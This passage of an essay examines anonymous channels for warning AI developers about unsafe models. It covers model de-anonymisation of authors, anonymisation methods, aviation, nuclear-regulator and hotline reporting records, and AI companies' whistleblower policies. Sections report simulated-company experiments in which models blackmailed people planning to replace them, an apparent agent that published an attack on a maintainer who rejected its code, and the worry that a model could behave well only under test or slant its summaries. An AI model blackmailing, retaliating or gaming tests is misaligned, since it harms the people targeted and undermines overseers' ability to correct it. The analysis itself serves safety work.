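In October 2026, OpenAI said that its models had helped it understand a recording device hidden in one of its offices and identify the employee who had planted it. Ordinary police work also played a part, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint against the engineer cites camera footage of him near the conference room and later checking behind the television that had held the device. It also cites his questions to a productivity tool about meeting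 rooms and calendars. These accounts don't show how much the models contributed, and the case concerns alleged eavesdropping, not advice. But an adviser who asked a company assistant how to report a concern anonymously would leave the same kind of record as the engineer's questions did.

None of these experiments or cases involved identifying which of thirty colleagues wrote a short technical warning. A company or an outside auditor could test this by asking thirty volunteers to each write a warning about the same imaginary fault, then having a model with access to their ordinary email try to match each warning to its author. Random guessing would get about one right. If the model got ten right, staff should know that before anyone promises them anonymity.

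Training or instructing models to refuse such requests would give the researcher only limited protection. When Wen and Li told models to protect the interviewee's privacy, the average identification rate in a sample of identifiable interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, and in 58% of them the model still described the person in some detail. Two of the five best configurations also used open-weight models, which anyone can run without the provider's restrictions, and attackers who develop their own model write its instructions themselves.

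### Rewriting the message

If the researcher cannot stop the eight from analysing the warning, the remaining defence is to change its text. Wen and Li tried several ways of changing the text of 143 interviews. The figures in the first row are so high because at least one model had already identified each of these interviews.

| Change to the text | Average identified, 12 configurations | Identified by the best configuration |
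|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Software masks names and similar details | 62% | 85% |
| Masking, then paraphrase by a model | 46% | 66% |
| A trained model finds identifying phrases for deletion | 35% | 56% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34% | 57% |

Masking fails because a job description, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps most of those facts. Wen and Li did not test translation into another language and back, but it would probably have a similar weakness.

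False details gave the lowest average, although some of the reasoning models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details are also a bad idea in a safety warning, because if the eight check one and find that it is false, they have a reason to dismiss the rest.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much information such rewriting destroys. They used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an AI agent had already linked to a person or a small group. In their method, AURA, a model first searches the web for details in the text that could identify the speaker. AURA then masks the risky passages and generates several replacements for them, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Another model tries to infer personal details from each version, a further check scores how much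 useful content is lost, and AURA picks the safest version.

Three models then tried to identify the speakers. The last column of the table shows how many pairs of facts a separate model could still recover, where each pair consists of one fact about the speaker and one from the interview.

| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software masks names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
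| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with a search for risky details | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

When the model was given detailed instructions about what to change and what to preserve, about twice as many people remained identifiable as when it was given brief instructions, probably because it kept more identifying details. An adviser who simply asks a chatbot to "make this anonymous but keep the meaning" may therefore get little protection.

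AURA kept 96% to 98% of the facts that Li and colleagues had catalogued about what the interviewees did and thought, so most of the information it lost was probably about who they were. The eight can do without much of that information, which makes the loss less serious than it looks. They may still want to know that the writer saw the network test, but a ring signature covering the thirty people who saw it could establish this without the text mentioning it.

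Neither study tested whether an engineer could still act on the rewritten text. Human readers judged 87% of AURA's rewrites faithful, but the interviews were about using AI at work, and a warning may depend on one exact number. Suppose the researcher writes, "On Tuesday I reran the network test with the helpdesk-style prompts, and the model got in 9 times out of 20, against 0 out of 20 with the usual ones." A cautious rewrite might be, "The model may do better on the network test when the prompts look like ordinary work." That removes the day, the prompts and the writer's role, but it also removes the result that makes the warning persuasive. An intermediary who understood the subject could keep the two counts and drop the day, but the counts would show that the source had seen the results.

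Tests against attackers who search the web are also unsuited to this purpose. A tool that looks for details the public could trace would not flag a remark from a meeting of six people. The researcher and each of the eight know who was in the room, but an outside intermediary would have to ask. A good procedure might be for the researcher first to remove anything that only a few colleagues know, and for a model or an intermediary then to change the style.

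Li and colleagues got good results with open-weight models small enough for a person or an intermediary to run privately. But their search for risky details used the web, so an adviser who copied this step would send pieces of the warning to a search company.

### A private place to discuss the system

The suspect model may read the warning too, and it may have a reason to unmask the researcher, as the executives and their staff do. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that people who oversee a powerful AI system need a setting that the system cannot observe.

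In the running example, the eight would want to discuss whether to retrain the model, which test to run next and which of them have doubts about the release. A model that could read the minutes might behave well on the planned test, or slant its summaries to reassure those with doubts. Keeping the discussion private also protects the researcher, because the eight might speculate about who wrote the warning.

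Critch and Krueger also consider using AI systems as middle managers that condense reports for the people above them, but caution that it is unclear how to ensure that these reports reflect reality rather than mere rationalisations. A company might well use such a system to sort safety concerns. Critch and Krueger add that if people privately fear a catastrophe but feel uncomfortable raising it, their fears will not affect the group's judgment. This supports having an anonymous channel as well as a private room.

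Keeping the discussion private from the system would deprive the eight of AI help they might badly need, and a meeting that leaves no record makes it easier to bury a warning. The privacy also ends once they act, because the model can learn something about their decision from a new entry in the test schedule. The device in OpenAI's conference room showed that a closed door is not enough to keep a discussion private. A modest version of the proposal would be to receive and discuss advice on separate computers that the suspect model cannot reach, and to keep a written record there.

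### Blackmail in a simulated company

When Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020, an AI system acting against its overseers was a hypothetical danger. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments at fictional companies, some models blackmailed the person who planned to replace them. Models also engaged in corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could lead to death, according to Anthropic's account in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion or error.

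The experiments show that models can behave this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in a real office. Anthropic designed the scenarios to give the models a great deal of autonomy and to obstruct their goals. A model handling ordinary office email would rarely face a threat to its position while also having blackmail material and the freedom to act.

Models have also changed a good deal since 2025. A newer model that refused to blackmail anyone in the same test would be reassuring only if it behaved the same way outside tests, and the researcher's warning is about a model that behaves differently outside them.

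The people in Anthropic's blackmail scenarios also posed a more immediate threat to the model than an adviser who recommends repeating a test would. The model could use blackmail to prevent something that was about to happen. Anthropic suggested that a model might act over a longer period against someone who posed no immediate danger, but it presented this as a hypothetical possibility, not a result.

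### Agents that have acted against people

AI agents have since caused harm outside simulations, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later dismissed safety staff who had helped investigate the break-in. An incident from February 2026 looks more like retaliation than the break-in does.

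Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh turned it down. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about the incident on February 12. He thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents.

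It is unclear how far the agent acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and warns that people are exaggerating what such agents do. On Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, humans were clearly behind much of the apparent AI behaviour. A person may therefore have prompted or approved the post about Shambaugh. If so, somebody used AI to attack a critic with little effort, which an adviser also has reason to fear.

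No AI system in these tests and incidents worked out who had written an anonymous warning to its developers and then harmed that person. Models have identified some authors when people asked them to, and have threatened people whose names they already had. A system that does both on its own initiative is still hypothetical, but no longer far-fetched.

Shambaugh was a target because he made the decision and his name was public. An agent could not write such a post about an adviser it could not identify, but it could easily find out who the eight executives are. The researcher's anonymity would not protect whoever halted the release, so the executives may also need protection if they are to act on the warning.

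## Records of confidential reporting in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and business

Pilots, nuclear engineers, diplomats and company employees have used official channels to warn and dissent for decades. Most of these channels are confidential or require a signature, so they are only indirect evidence about anonymous advice. But their records show how many people write, what happens to them afterwards and, less often, whether anyone acts on their reports.

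### A near miss that one airline kept to itself

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, DC, through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, identified as United in *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016), warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

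The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme on April 30, 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because anyone who reported misreading a clearance would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. The FAA recognised that its role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA.

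The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space agency, to receive the reports, because NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding. NASA said in 1996 that it had taken many years of effort to build support and trust for the idea of a national reporting system.

### One report, from form to alert

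Suppose a co-pilot taxiing in heavy rain turns towards a closed strip of pavement because the painted X marking it is hard to see. Nobody is hurt, and the co-pilot fills in a form on the ASRS website. The top of the form, called the identity strip, holds the co-pilot's name and contact details.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then screen the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can tell a trivial slip from a serious one. They sort the report by subject, combine it with any others about the same event, and decide whether it deserves full analysis. If it does, one of them may telephone the co-pilot with questions. The analysts then remove everything that could identify the co-pilot, return the strip as a receipt and destroy the original report. The edited version goes into a database that anyone can search.

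If the analysts see a hazard, they also alert whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA, but they cannot order anyone to act. In 2023 they sent an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. A representative replied that the area met official standards, but that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and issued 130 alerts, of which 108 drew a response, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports, compared with one for every 11 at the start. The analysts may have become more selective, or more of the reports may describe mistakes that no airport or manufacturer could have prevented.

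### The returned name and the limited immunity

The system offers confidentiality rather than anonymity, because the analysts know who a reporter is until they return the identification strip, although FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, describes the reporter as anonymous. The protection is unusually strong because NASA then has no name on file for a court to demand or a thief to steal, though an analyst might still remember a telephone call. The FAA states that there has been no breach under NASA's management. That record would not include a leak that nobody noticed, but pilots would probably have noticed if the FAA had regularly used their reports against them.

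The strip is also valuable to the co-pilot. FAA rules forbid using the report itself as grounds for punishment, but the agency may learn of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. It can then find that the co-pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the co-pilot's licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the co-pilot had no violation in the previous five years, and the co-pilot can prove that they reported the mistake within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or mistakes that reveal a lack of competence.

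Only the co-pilot holds the proof and decides whether to produce it. An AI company's channel could give the researcher a similar receipt. If the model later caused harm, the receipt would show that the researcher had warned the eight executives, but it would be dangerous if one of them found it first.

The promise of confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents or crimes either. NASA tells people not to send these to ASRS, and forwards any that arrive to the responsible agencies with the sender's name attached. This boundary works tolerably well in aviation, where it is usually clear whether an accident has happened, but it would be harder to apply to AI. If the model in the running example had broken into a real network during a test, the event could be both a safety fault and a crime, and the researcher might not know which rule applied.

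### Why the reports cannot measure accident rates

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports. It averaged about 400 a month when it began in 1976, and NASA says it now receives over 10,000 in a typical month. This roughly 25-fold increase happened without flying becoming 25 times as dangerous, because the number of reports depends on how much people fly and how many of those involved decide to report a problem, as well as on how often something goes wrong.

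Suppose 1,000 crews a month make a certain mistake and 5% of them report it, producing 50 reports. Better training then cuts the mistakes to 750, while an easier form raises the share who report to 10%. The system now receives 75 reports, so reports have risen by half although mistakes have fallen by a quarter.

Either a rise or a fall in reports can be interpreted as good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed a surge in reports in 2023. When reports to a smaller aviation programme fell during the first half of 2025, ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested improved safety as one explanation, but acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part. ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is little evidence about the safety of the remaining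 flights.

The immunity also affects who reports, because pilots have more to gain from reporting a mistake within ten days if they think a controller saw it.

Still, a single good report can show that a hazard exists, which is all the researcher needs to do. NASA credits ASRS with considerable influence on the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA also concedes that no one can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

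### Three channels for disagreeing with an agency

The researcher is challenging an employer's plans, which a pilot who reports a faded marking rarely does. Three other American reporting systems are closer to the researcher's situation.

NASA set up the NASA Safety Reporting System, a separate channel for its own staff and contractors, in 1987, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It is meant for people who have reported a hazard locally without result, or who fear reprisal if they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the safety of American nuclear plants, lets employees and contractors file a Differing Professional Opinion against an established agency position. Under NRC guidance, a related procedure, non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft. The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, during the Vietnam War, lets diplomats object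 to foreign policy.

| System | Who reads the message | Do they know who wrote it? | What the sender receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA analysts, then anyone who can fix the hazard | Only the analysts, until they return the strip | The identity strip |
| NASA Safety Reporting System | An outside contractor, then NASA's headquarters safety office | Only the contractor | A similar identity slip |
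| NRC Differing Professional Opinions | A review panel and a senior manager | Yes | A written decision, with a right of appeal |
| State Department Dissent Channel | The Policy Planning Staff and other senior officials | Yes | A written reply, normally within 60 working days |

The two channels that must reply to senders have their names. The other two don't keep names, so they can't reply. SecureDrop's codenames would make it possible to reply without having the sender's name.

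The NASA channel already existed in January 2003, when foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report reproduces a strong objection that one of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote in an email but never sent. The shuttle broke up on its return, 16 days after launch. A report sent through a contractor might not have reached the right manager in time. Rocha's colleagues also knew what he thought, so removing his name would have hidden little, and the same is true for the researcher and the other known objector.

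Three well-known messages through the Dissent Channel had no clear effect on policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but no strikes followed. In 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. The State Department's rules forbid reprisals, but the White House press secretary said that diplomats who objected should support the policy or leave. In July 2021, 23 diplomats warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged a faster evacuation. The next day, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but this was too soon for the message to have been the main cause.

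All three messages became public through leaks. Diplomats have little reason to leak a message that persuaded its readers, so the public record probably makes the channel look less effective than it is. A congressional committee later demanded the Afghanistan message, and the department eventually let members read it with the names removed. This hid the signers' identities from Congress, but the officials who had received the original still had the names.

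### Fear of reprisal at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of staff surveys going back more than 20 years. In 1994, 25% of respondents thought the climate for filing a differing opinion was favourable and 40% did not. Some described filing as "suicidal to your career". The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but did not change significantly after 2009.

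The 2015 survey also asked whether staff would use the formal procedures. About 62% were willing and about 15% were not. Of the unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences, which amounts to roughly one in eight of all staff. About a third of staff thought that using the procedures damaged a career, and half did not know. If the thirty people who saw the network test had similar attitudes, about four of them would be too afraid to sign a warning. The real number could be higher, because NRC employees have civil-service protections and a formal right to dissent.

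There is less evidence on whether reprisals happened. In 2010 the agency's inspector general found several employees whose performance ratings had fallen right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the reason. The internal study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, and suggested that victims may not complain because they expect not to be believed or to face further retaliation. Senator Edward Markey said that a growing number of whistleblowers at the NRC had contacted his office, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014).

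The study also included a survey of people who had filed differing opinions, but the NRC blacked out the results before releasing them, arguing that so few people had answered that the figures could identify them. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) draws on the missing page, which Lochbaum obtained from a confidential source. The percentages suggested that nine people had answered in 2013. In 2016 everyone who answered said they had suffered a negative consequence, but the figures did not show whether this was one person or several.

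Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the NRC's reason for the redaction bogus, since the page named nobody. But the agency's concern had some basis, because answers can sometimes be traced to people even without names. Staff file fewer than a dozen differing opinions a year, and many of the authors are publicly known. If everyone gave the same answer, a manager who knew that someone had taken part would also know what that person had said. The eight could make the same deduction from an "anonymous" survey of the thirty if all thirty said they were worried about the model.

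The study did not examine how often differing opinions changed decisions. The NRC evidently expects some to succeed, since it requires managers to consider recognising employees whose objections improved an outcome.

The programme has drawn criticism because it takes time to answer every objection, as it must. The NRC revised it in 2026. An official quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* said that the agency had been slow to resolve differing views and that many were not very significant for safety. Congress had told the agency to keep the effect of a differing opinion on its schedule in proportion to the danger. That is a reasonable aim, but someone has to judge the danger before the review, and eight executives with a release date would be tempted to judge it small.

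Signed dissent also leaves a record that outsiders can request. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC for non-concurrences filed by its staff, as part of an inquiry into the agency's sweeping revision of its rules. An anonymous channel could also leave such a record by keeping each warning and the developers' response, even if it kept nothing about the author.

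### What company hotlines receive

Businesses have far more data. NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, analysed 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (NAVEX, 2026) found that the median organisation received 55% of its reports anonymously. Safecall (2026), another provider, reports that 56% of its cases are anonymous.

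Only about 28% of all workplace reports are anonymous when NAVEX's anonymous share for each type of report is weighted by how common that type is. The median gives small and large organisations equal weight, and large employers that record many face-to-face complaints probably account for much of the difference between it and the 28% figure.

In the median organisation, investigators at least partly confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. The table, which also uses medians, shows that the reporting route matters as well.

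| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Confirmed by investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| In person, by email or by other means | 3% | 60% |

Investigators confirm website reports more often than telephone reports, the opposite of what would be expected if anonymity were the main reason that reports go unconfirmed. Part of the gap in confirmation rates between named and anonymous reports may come from face-to-face complaints, which are nearly always named. Managers may record these complaints only after finding them plausible.

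The subject of a report also contributes to the 16-point gap. Employees made 40% of discrimination reports anonymously, and investigators confirmed 32% of all discrimination reports. For data privacy, 8% of reports were anonymous and 74% were confirmed. A lost laptop is easier to verify than a manager's motives, and safer to report under one's own name. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of anonymity alone on a report's reliability.

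Another bias works in the opposite direction, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Such cases are probably more common when investigators cannot question the sender. If investigators set aside 30 of every 100 anonymous reports for this reason and confirmed 34% of the rest, they would have confirmed about 24 of the original 100. Most anonymous senders do not return to answer questions. In the median organisation, senders came back to 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% the year before.

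Even 24% is well above the 10% chance of danger at which the eight should repeat the network test. The comparison is loose, because a confirmed complaint about a colleague differs from a correct warning about a model. But it gives the eight little reason to ignore a message just because it is unsigned.

Speed could be a bigger problem. The median organisation took 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before. The release is five weeks away, so an investigation at that pace would leave the eight with one week to act on the result.

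Hotlines at small companies also receive few reports. At NAVEX's median rate of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a company with 400 staff would receive six or seven a year, and only about one every two years would concern health, safety or the environment. NAVEX excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports, so a typical company of that size would not appear in its figures. A hotline built for complaints about colleagues might give its operators almost no practice at handling a warning about a model.

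### Reports, fines and lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used earlier NAVEX data to study whether internal reports help companies. The data covered nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

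Their 2018 working paper gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), compares firms that differed by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between firms, in how actively they used their systems.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
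|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

They found no evidence that firms with more internal reports also had more reports to outside regulators. This counts against the worry that heavy use of an internal channel mainly leads employees to complain elsewhere.

These firms did not get their hotlines at random, so good management could explain part of the result. A well-run firm may encourage people to report and also get sued less. In the working paper, firms with weaker governance used their systems less, which fits this explanation. But a firm with more misconduct would probably have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting. It is unclear which bias is larger.

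The outcomes are also not closely related to AI safety. More than half of the reports concerned human resources, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Stubben and Welch could not read the text of any report, so they could not check whether a particular warning had prevented a lawsuit. Their study gives executives a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, but it provides little evidence about whether a hotline would stop the release of a dangerous model.

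### Which features would suit a secretive AI project

The most useful idea to borrow from aviation is to separate the people who receive a warning from those who can punish its author. At the researcher's company, the eight do both. An outside body could receive the warnings instead, question the researcher, remove identifying details and then destroy the record of the researcher's name, as NASA's analysts do. If it screened the warning within five working days, the eight would have four weeks left before the release. The analysts would need to understand AI models well enough to remove identifying details without losing the technical point, and a secretive project would have to trust them with confidential information.

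Staff could help design the channel. FAA's *NASA Reporting* calls the early involvement of an advisory committee from across aviation a major factor in ASRS's success. But ASRS had years to earn trust, and an AI project may reach its most dangerous stage before its staff have seen the channel handle a difficult case.

Other features of ASRS depend on the size of the industry. Removing a name protects the reporter better when hundreds of crews use the same airport each week than when thirty people saw one test. Sharing lessons is also more useful when several companies face the same hazard. United's near miss was relevant to TWA because both airlines flew the same approach, and an alert that models may behave differently when a task looks like an exam might be equally relevant to a rival AI company. But if only one company had a model with the ability an alert described, the alert would mainly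 reveal that the model existed.

ASRS also relies on a regulator. NASA's alerts are requests, but some go to the FAA, which can change a procedure or enforce a rule. The NRC likewise oversees how nuclear companies treat employees who raise concerns. "NRC Issues Chilling Effect Letter to Holtec" (NRC, 2026) reported that inspectors had found a chilled work environment, the NRC's term for a workplace where fear of speaking up extends beyond an isolated case. An intermediary that can only write to the same eight executives has much less influence.

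Finally, aviation has a steady supply of minor incidents, which give analysts practice and let them see patterns before an accident. AI companies could collect similar incidents by asking staff to report every odd test result and every occasion when a model exceeded its permissions. If each of the 400 employees reported one oddity a month, the researcher's warning would be one of about 13 reports that day, and the eight would learn little from the fact that somebody had used the channel.

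## Channels run by AI developers and required by law

The researcher may not have to wait for an outside body, because several AI developers already run anonymous reporting channels and California requires the largest developers to have one. The published policies show what the companies promise their staff, but they are weak evidence of how well the channels work, because a company can promise anonymity that no one has tested.

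### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the tests and safeguards the company commits to as its models become more dangerous. In December 2025 Anthropic published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of the RSP. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) campaigns for developers to publish such rules. According to its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish them, after OpenAI in 2024, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

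Anthropic wrote the rules for its employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators can apparently report too. People report through a tool from NAVEX, a hotline company. Their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that officer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies, gives Anthropic full marks for letting investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters.

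The December 2025 text guarantees anonymity only within the NAVEX tool. An employee who emails the officer directly or agrees to a meeting gets confidentiality at best. Even an employee who uses NAVEX could still be identified from records on a company laptop, or by an officer who recognises a colleague's argument.

The researcher's warning may or may not qualify at a company with these rules. A badly designed test of hacking ability might breach a safety policy that required a reliable test before release, but if the policy only required some test, advice to design a better one would not concern a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a separate forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, but mentions anonymity only for the channel that handles breaches. Staff who want to suggest an improvement without reporting a breach may therefore have to give their names. Anthropic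 told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy also covers credible safety concerns that don't involve breaking a specific rule, so an unpublished policy may fill this gap.

Anthropic has since added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to the March 24, 2026 entry in its log of RSP changes (Anthropic, 2023). The informal route would help a researcher who is unsure, but anyone who asks a question under their own name becomes the obvious suspect if an anonymous report on the same subject arrives a week later.

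### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) has a much wider scope. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. An "AI safety concern" can be any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include emerging risks from new model abilities and gaps in the launch process. The researcher's warning would easily qualify, and a reasonable belief that the issue needs more attention is enough to raise it.

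OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because resolving them often takes a lot of context. Staff who are uncomfortable with that can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can reply through the line without learning who is writing. OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify an anonymous reporter, but the policy doesn't give staff a way to check this.

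After a safety concern arrives, Compliance discusses it with subject-matter experts. They try to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They may also conclude that the right people are already handling it.

Each of these steps has a drawback for the researcher. The best-qualified experts on the network test are probably among the thirty people who saw it, so Compliance might show the text to the colleagues most able to recognise its author. Compliance could also decide not to tell the eight executives anything because they already know about the test, although they may not have noticed the flaw in its design.

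OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns also sets no deadline. OpenAI promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell the reporter when the review has ended. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. With five weeks until release, the response to a safety concern could come too late.

The same policy lists unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as an example of misconduct, so staff might break the rules by setting up their own Dissent group on company computers or sending technical details to an outside adviser. OpenAI makes an exception for reports to government authorities, which staff can make at any time without telling the company.

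### How the developers score

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, scores nine developers' reporting policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of the criteria from an international standard, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive and the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, and added some specific to AI. It based the scores on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, up to June 3, 2026.

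| Developer | Overall | Channels and access | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Quality checks | AI-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
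| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind has no public reporting policy of its own. Its staff rely on Google's code of conduct and internal policies, which Google described in the survey. Meta shows its whistleblower policy only to the people it covers, but told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for AI risks. Under that procedure, anonymous reports would eventually reach the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who can act on a warning. Reaching people who can act matters more to the researcher than most of the criteria do.

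xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its score rests on answers from 2025. It allowed anonymous reports then, but described no technical measures to protect the sender, and the policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. The researcher's warning would not have qualified.

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba's code of ethics directs reports of legal or policy violations to a compliance officer. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published policy, and Z.ai skipped this part of the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute gives a zero wherever it has no information, so a zero does not prove that staff have no channel. Meta's overall score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, probably at least partly because Meta answered the survey for the first time in between.

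The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. In the winter edition, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 10 for two-way contact with anonymous reporters. In the summer edition all three scored 0, although OpenAI's policy from January 2026 promises such contact. Restoring those 10 points would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6. Google's summer entry also lists an average of 9 for the four AI-specific criteria, although it scored 10 on each. Correcting the average would raise Google's overall score to about 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic.

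The weighting also suits a different purpose. Two-way anonymous contact, which the researcher could hardly do without, makes up only 2.5% of the overall score, because the score is an average of the five groups and this contact is one of eight criteria in its group. None of the 29 criteria measures whether a warning reaches someone who can delay a release, or whether a determined employer could work out who wrote it. OpenAI received full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, apparently because its policy sets deadlines for them, but those deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct.

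### Missing figures on use

All nine developers scored zero for measuring how well their channels work. None publishes regular figures on how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous or what happens afterwards. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual statistics on whistleblowing, so size and commercial sensitivity do not prevent companies from publishing such figures. Anthropic has come closest. It informally gave METR some information about the use of its channel during a review of the RSP, and it has committed to internal and external reviews of how well it follows its reporting rules.

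AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. These figures would help the researcher decide whether to trust the channel. But small numbers could expose the people who reported, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared when it withheld its survey of dissenters. If a company of 400 people announced that it had received one AI safety report in the third quarter, every manager would know that someone had used the channel. The company could instead publish totals covering several years, or an outside body could combine the figures of several companies.

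AIWI also gives a reason for caution about internal channels. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported inside their company, while 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented involved people who had reported internally. These percentages describe different groups, so they do not show how much an internal report increases the risk of retaliation. Part of the pattern is almost inevitable, because a company is unlikely to punish someone for a report it does not know about. Still, the figures suggest that employees who report internally should care a great deal about whether the company can identify them.

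### California's SB 53

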